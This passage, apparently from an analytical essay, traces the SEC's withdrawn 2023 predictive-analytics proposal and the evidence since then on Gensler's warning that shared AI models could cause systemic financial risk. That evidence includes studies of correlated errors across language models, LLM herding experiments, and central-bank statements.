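The SEC conceded that the rule could create barriers to entry and economies of scale, making it harder for small firms to compete. Peirce thought this was inevitable, and if she was right, the rule would have favoured large firms and large suppliers. That matters more for Gensler's warning about systemic risk than for the conflicts of interest the rule was meant to address, because a shared error would be more likely with fewer firms and fewer models.

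### From a planned second proposal to withdrawal

William Birdthistle, the SEC official who had led much of the drafting, told a congressional hearing in September 2023 that the breadth of the definition concerned him too, and he invited alternatives. At an industry conference in March 2024, he said the definition would probably have to change, but he did not expect the SEC to abandon the project (Mulholland, *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*).

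On 16 May 2024, Gensler announced that he had asked his staff to consider seeking comment on a modified proposal (Gensler, 2024, *Jack Bogle, Haystacks, and Putting the Interest of the Clients First*). Mulholland reports that a week later he told an ICI conference that the substance of the comment letters had persuaded him, not their number or who wrote them. He continued to defend the rule's purpose. The SEC's agenda that summer set a nonbinding target of October 2024 for the new version, according to PLANADVISER's *Swing Pricing, Predictive Analytics, Safeguarding SEC Proposals to be Re-Proposed*.

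In June 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit weakened part of the proposal's legal basis when it struck down the SEC's 2023 rules on advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. It held that section 211(h) concerns retail customers and gives the SEC no power over private funds. The predictive analytics proposal relied on the same section and also covered investors in funds that advisers manage, so the SEC would probably have had to drop private funds from it. The decision did much less damage to the proposal's core, which concerned ordinary people using apps and robo-advisers. Gensler had announced the month before that he was reconsidering the proposal, so the decision cannot explain why he did.

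The new version did not appear in October. By the end of the year, the SEC had moved it to 2025 on its agenda, according to IPA's *The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Looks Ahead to 2025*. In November, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the ICI asked Gensler to stop work on all unfinished rules (ICI, 2024). Gensler left in January 2025, and Paul Atkins became chair that April.

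On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal together with 13 others from Gensler's time and earlier. It gave little explanation. Its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* stated that the SEC did not intend to issue final rules on these proposals and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of the areas. Nine days earlier, Atkins had told Congress that the SEC was "returning rulemaking to regular order", according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers*. *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, in the trade publication 401(k) Specialist, linked the withdrawal to Trump's January order pausing pending federal rules.

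The withdrawal means that a later SEC will have to start again if it wants to regulate predictive analytics, according to the law firm Proskauer. It cannot reopen the comment period and then go straight to a final rule, as Gensler's SEC sometimes did with old proposals. Another withdrawn proposal on Proskauer's list was closer to Gensler's systemic warning because it addressed investment advisers' dependence on outside companies. It would have required advisers to investigate and monitor the companies that provide their critical services, though each adviser would have checked only its own suppliers.

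### SEC policy on AI since then

In March 2025, between Gensler's departure and Atkins's arrival, the SEC held a roundtable on AI in finance. Caroline Crenshaw, a Democratic commissioner who had suggested the event, had read all the comments on the 2023 proposal. In *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry* (Crenshaw, 2025), she acknowledged that many commenters thought the proposal's definition was too broad and that the proposal overlapped with existing duties. She wanted to return to basic questions, such as what AI is and how firms use it. She also asked whether AI brought "systemic market or volatility risks", which the 2023 proposal had not been designed to address.

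Under Atkins, the SEC has encouraged the use of AI, including its own. In August 2025, it set up a task force under Valerie Szczepanik, its chief AI officer, to make the agency more innovative and efficient (SEC, 2025). The SEC says the task force's duties include "removing barriers to progress" and maintaining governance. These duties concern the agency's own work rather than the models that financial firms share.

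The question of how apps treat their customers returned in 2026, when brokerages began to offer AI agents that can trade. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed Atkins to explain the SEC's view of brokerage and investment advice from these agents. They raised investor protection, the duties of broker-dealers, market integrity and the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Their concern about developers is similar to Gensler's complaint that financial regulators lack authority over the companies building the models.

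On 9 November 2026, the SEC held another roundtable, on "machine-understandable data and super intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for artificial intelligence (Alois, 2026, *SEC And AI*). The programme covered how firms use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it further. Atkins saw an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient, but warned that the technology depends entirely on the integrity of its inputs (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*).

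Better data standards could weaken or strengthen a monoculture. If any program can read company filings directly, small firms have less need to buy the same information from a dominant data aggregator. But an error in a filing would then reach every firm's model at the same time, with no supplier to catch it.

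## What evidence and events since 2024 show about the warning

In 2023, Gensler supported his premises mostly with analogies and older precedents. Since then, researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors and have tested them in trading experiments. This work provides some direct evidence on whether firms would get similar signals and act alike. Much less is known about how many firms depend on each supplier.

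### Few suppliers, cautious users

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board told the G20 countries that regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks and had significant gaps in their knowledge, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). The supply of AI models in general does look concentrated. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that thousands of companies use models from a very small number of providers. They wrote the paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. They also cite an estimate that ChatGPT has more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions, but subscriptions reveal little about which models banks use.

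Their figures for older financial software are more relevant. The four largest suppliers of risk management systems have over half of that market, and the three largest suppliers of reporting and analytics software have over 60% of theirs. Financial firms therefore already relied on a few suppliers for some of their judgements, as Gensler expected them to do with AI.

Rival models give firms more choice than they had in 2023. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A bank that can accept that lag does not have to rent a model from a market leader, so an outage at the leader need not affect it. But many banks could still download the same open-weight model, and Cecchetti and colleagues warn that decentralised models may escape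 oversight.

Firms have adopted the technology quickly. Seers (2026) reports a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own. But in trading, the Bank of England found that firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Gensler's premise that thousands of firms would build on these models looks much stronger than it did in 2023, but so far firms mostly don't use them for decisions that could move markets.

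AI used for research can still spread an error. If analysts at fifty firms ask the same model to summarise a company's accounts and it overlooks a large debt, all fifty will start from the same mistake. Some analysts will probably notice, but that protection would disappear if the model also placed the trades.

### Why several suppliers may not mean independent judgements

Having more suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. Kim tested this by looking at questions that two models both got wrong, since good models will agree when they are right. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions,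 the average was 42% and the chance level was 13%.

Some of this agreement would occur among people too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The comparison with chance therefore probably exaggerates how much more the models agree than human experts would.

More accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong, which is more worrying for Gensler's critics. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. Kim's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time when both were wrong. On the second leaderboard, a shared company or underlying architecture added about seven or eight points, while the same increase in accuracy added five.

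Firms want the most accurate models, so they may end up with similar errors even if they buy from competing developers. One likely reason is that developers train on much of the same public text. Another is that better models no longer make the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions where the same evidence misleads them all. Kim also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which a regulator would count as two suppliers, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the models.

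Kim's third test is closer to a lending decision. Twenty models from five companies rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Under the formula for average errors given earlier, a thousand firms whose errors were this correlated would together judge no more accurately than one or two firms with independent errors. The true correlation is probably lower, because any oddity in the human rating counts as an error for every model.

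The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers ranking people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Lenders with different models might similarly all reject the same borrower, which would be unfair to the borrower but would not endanger the lenders. A financial crisis is more likely to start when lenders all approve the same bad loans.

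### Two kinds of herding in the laboratory

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with language models. They used two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one model from Meta and one from Amazon.

In the simplest version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, it rises to 70, because the purchase suggests a good signal. A second trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at 50, since the two signals cancel out, and should sell. Traders in this version should always follow their own signal rather than copy the crowd.

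Across the versions, the models followed their own signals in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models ignored their signals and traded on other people's actions at most 9% of the time, compared with around 20% for the professionals, and usually bet against the crowd when they did. In another version, the price adjusts so slowly that following the crowd can be profitable. The models were reluctant to follow the crowd even when Hansen and Lee told them when it would pay.

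This result is reassuring about copying, but Gensler was mainly worried about shared signals. Hansen and Lee state that monoculture is not their focus, and their experiment excludes it by giving each trader a separate signal. If each signal is wrong 30% of the time, eight traders following independent signals will all be wrong about once in 15,000 rounds, compared with 30% of rounds if they follow one shared signal. The models avoid copying each other in the experiment because they rely on their own information, but that reliance would make them move together if the information came from one supplier.

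In a variation closer to Gensler's concern, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and the models then made very few rational decisions. The models had apparently learned the usual human associations with these colours from their training. A confusing label in a widely used data feed could therefore mislead many firms' models at once, even if none of them copied another.

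Other experiments give mixed results. According to Hansen and Lee, Henning and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to price an asset close to its fundamental value, which should make bubbles less likely. But the models in that experiment could calculate the value because they knew the expected dividends and interest rates, whereas real investors have to guess. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that different models behaved very differently in an experiment with six agents trading over fifty periods. This does not necessarily conflict with Kim's results, because an exam question has a right answer, while a speculator has to guess what other traders will do. Using several suppliers may therefore add more diversity in trading than in credit assessment.

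*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) studied a simulated market made up entirely of AI traders and found that they acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. Two human investors who both expect prices to fall may not both sell, because one hesitates or is reluctant to accept a loss. Without such hesitation, AI traders that share a forecast would be more likely to make the same trades.

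Firms with the same model can still trade differently because they have different mandates. If a model forecasts that long-term government bonds will lose value, a hedge fund that bought them with borrowed money may sell at once. A pension fund may keep them because it holds them to match pensions it must pay decades later, and the present value of those pensions falls along with the value of the bonds. The Bank of England observes that hedge funds move in and out of bonds more readily than pension funds do. Different mandates do the least to keep firms from selling at the same time in a crisis, when risk limits and lenders' demands for cash force very different firms to sell.

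The size of the remaining danger is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers in their theory of shared models, and they describe fitting the theory to data from real deployments and markets as the central open problem.

### What official bodies say

Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven existing features of AI that could increase systemic risk. They rank model uniformity third in importance, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the concentration of suppliers, and link it to four of the five sources of systemic risk they identify. They cite Gensler and Bailey's paper, but add that monoculture is not new in finance, where people learn the same theory from the same textbooks. Their list is based on expert judgement and does not measure the size of each risk.

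They also support Gensler's premise that existing rules miss the danger. Traditional stress tests map what banks owe one another, so they do not capture a flaw in a model that all the banks use. Proposals from Cecchetti and colleagues include adjusting capital requirements, strengthening circuit breakers (rules that pause trading after sharp price moves) and labelling financial products that use AI.

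The Bank of England has gone further towards testing the problem. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), in April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said its tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The three institutions will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and look for what makes the models act alike.

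In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She asked whether markets might need "kill switches" to limit or stop all trading if faulty models cause a meltdown. A halt would give firms time to find the fault, but if nobody found it, they would return to the market with the same models and forecasts. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators have to limit dependence on any single model in advance. Breeden did not propose such a limit, which is closer to the diversity Gensler asked for.

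Her most immediate concern was cyberattacks, and the Financial Stability Board's August 2026 warning also focused on them. According to the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. The letter also warned of a disorderly fall in markets, partly because of stretched valuations. The Board's summary does not mention firms making the same mistake because they share a model.

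These dangers are easy to confuse because each involves AI and something that many firms have in common.

| Danger | What firms have in common | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monoculture | A model or data source | They make the same wrong judgement |
| Cyberattack | Software or a supplier | An attack disrupts them together |
| Overvaluation | Investments in AI | Prices fall and they lose money together |

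A supplier can be involved in more than one of these risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes the August letter's warning about "highly concentrated third-party service providers", which resembles Gensler's but concerns cyberattacks. Dependence on such providers caused trouble in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers at once.

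No regulator or public inquiry appears to have blamed a market crash on firms sharing an AI model. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes the harm Breeden warned of as plausible, not as something that has happened. Cecchetti and colleagues note that even the flash crashes associated with older trading algorithms have had limited effects, with prices recovering quickly. This record counts against the idea that a crisis was already close in 2023. It is weaker evidence that monoculture has done no damage, because finding such damage would require knowing which firms used which models, and regulators have only begun to collect that information.

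### The bubble warning of November 2026

In a CNN interview in November 2026, Gensler again linked AI to financial trouble, but with a different argument. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he expected a recession to start before the 2028 presidential election. He argued that investors pay for a new technology's infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, and that at some point investment stops growing and then shrinks.

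Cailianshe (财联社, 2026), in *前SEC主席重磅研判*, reports more of the interview. Gensler cited an estimate of $800 billion a year for investment in AI infrastructure and said that lenders had lent too much, too quickly. He said circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals were hiding how much lenders stood to lose. He thought the largest technology companies might survive, but heavily indebted firms that rent computing power to AI developers could go bankrupt. He expected a recession like the one after the dot-com bubble, milder than that of 2008.

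In this account, the damage comes from borrowing and from revenue that falls short of hopes, so it could happen even if every bank used a different model, or none at all. Conversely, monoculture could cause a crisis in mortgages or government bonds while AI companies were earning excellent profits. If a recession does begin by 2028, the timing will match one of the years Gensler named in 2023, but that alone won't show that he was right about the cause.

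The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 also fits Gensler's new warning much better than his old one. Scott Galloway, a New York University professor whom Cailianshe also cites, said that demand for AI infrastructure comes increasingly from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If large developers cut their spending, he warned, chipmakers, data centre operators and lenders could suffer. This is also dependence on a few AI companies, but as customers rather than as suppliers of models. Even the new warning is disputed. Cailianshe quotes the market strategist Ed Yardeni, who thought the fall might be only a correction and noted that chipmakers' shares had become cheaper relative to earnings than the market as a whole.

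The two warnings could still prove to be connected. The boom in AI data centres is too recent for any lender to have data on how such loans perform in a bust, a data gap that Gensler and Bailey described in 2020. Nobody has yet shown that many lenders relied on similar models to approve these loans, but if they did, an investigation into any losses might find that this monoculture helped cause the bubble.
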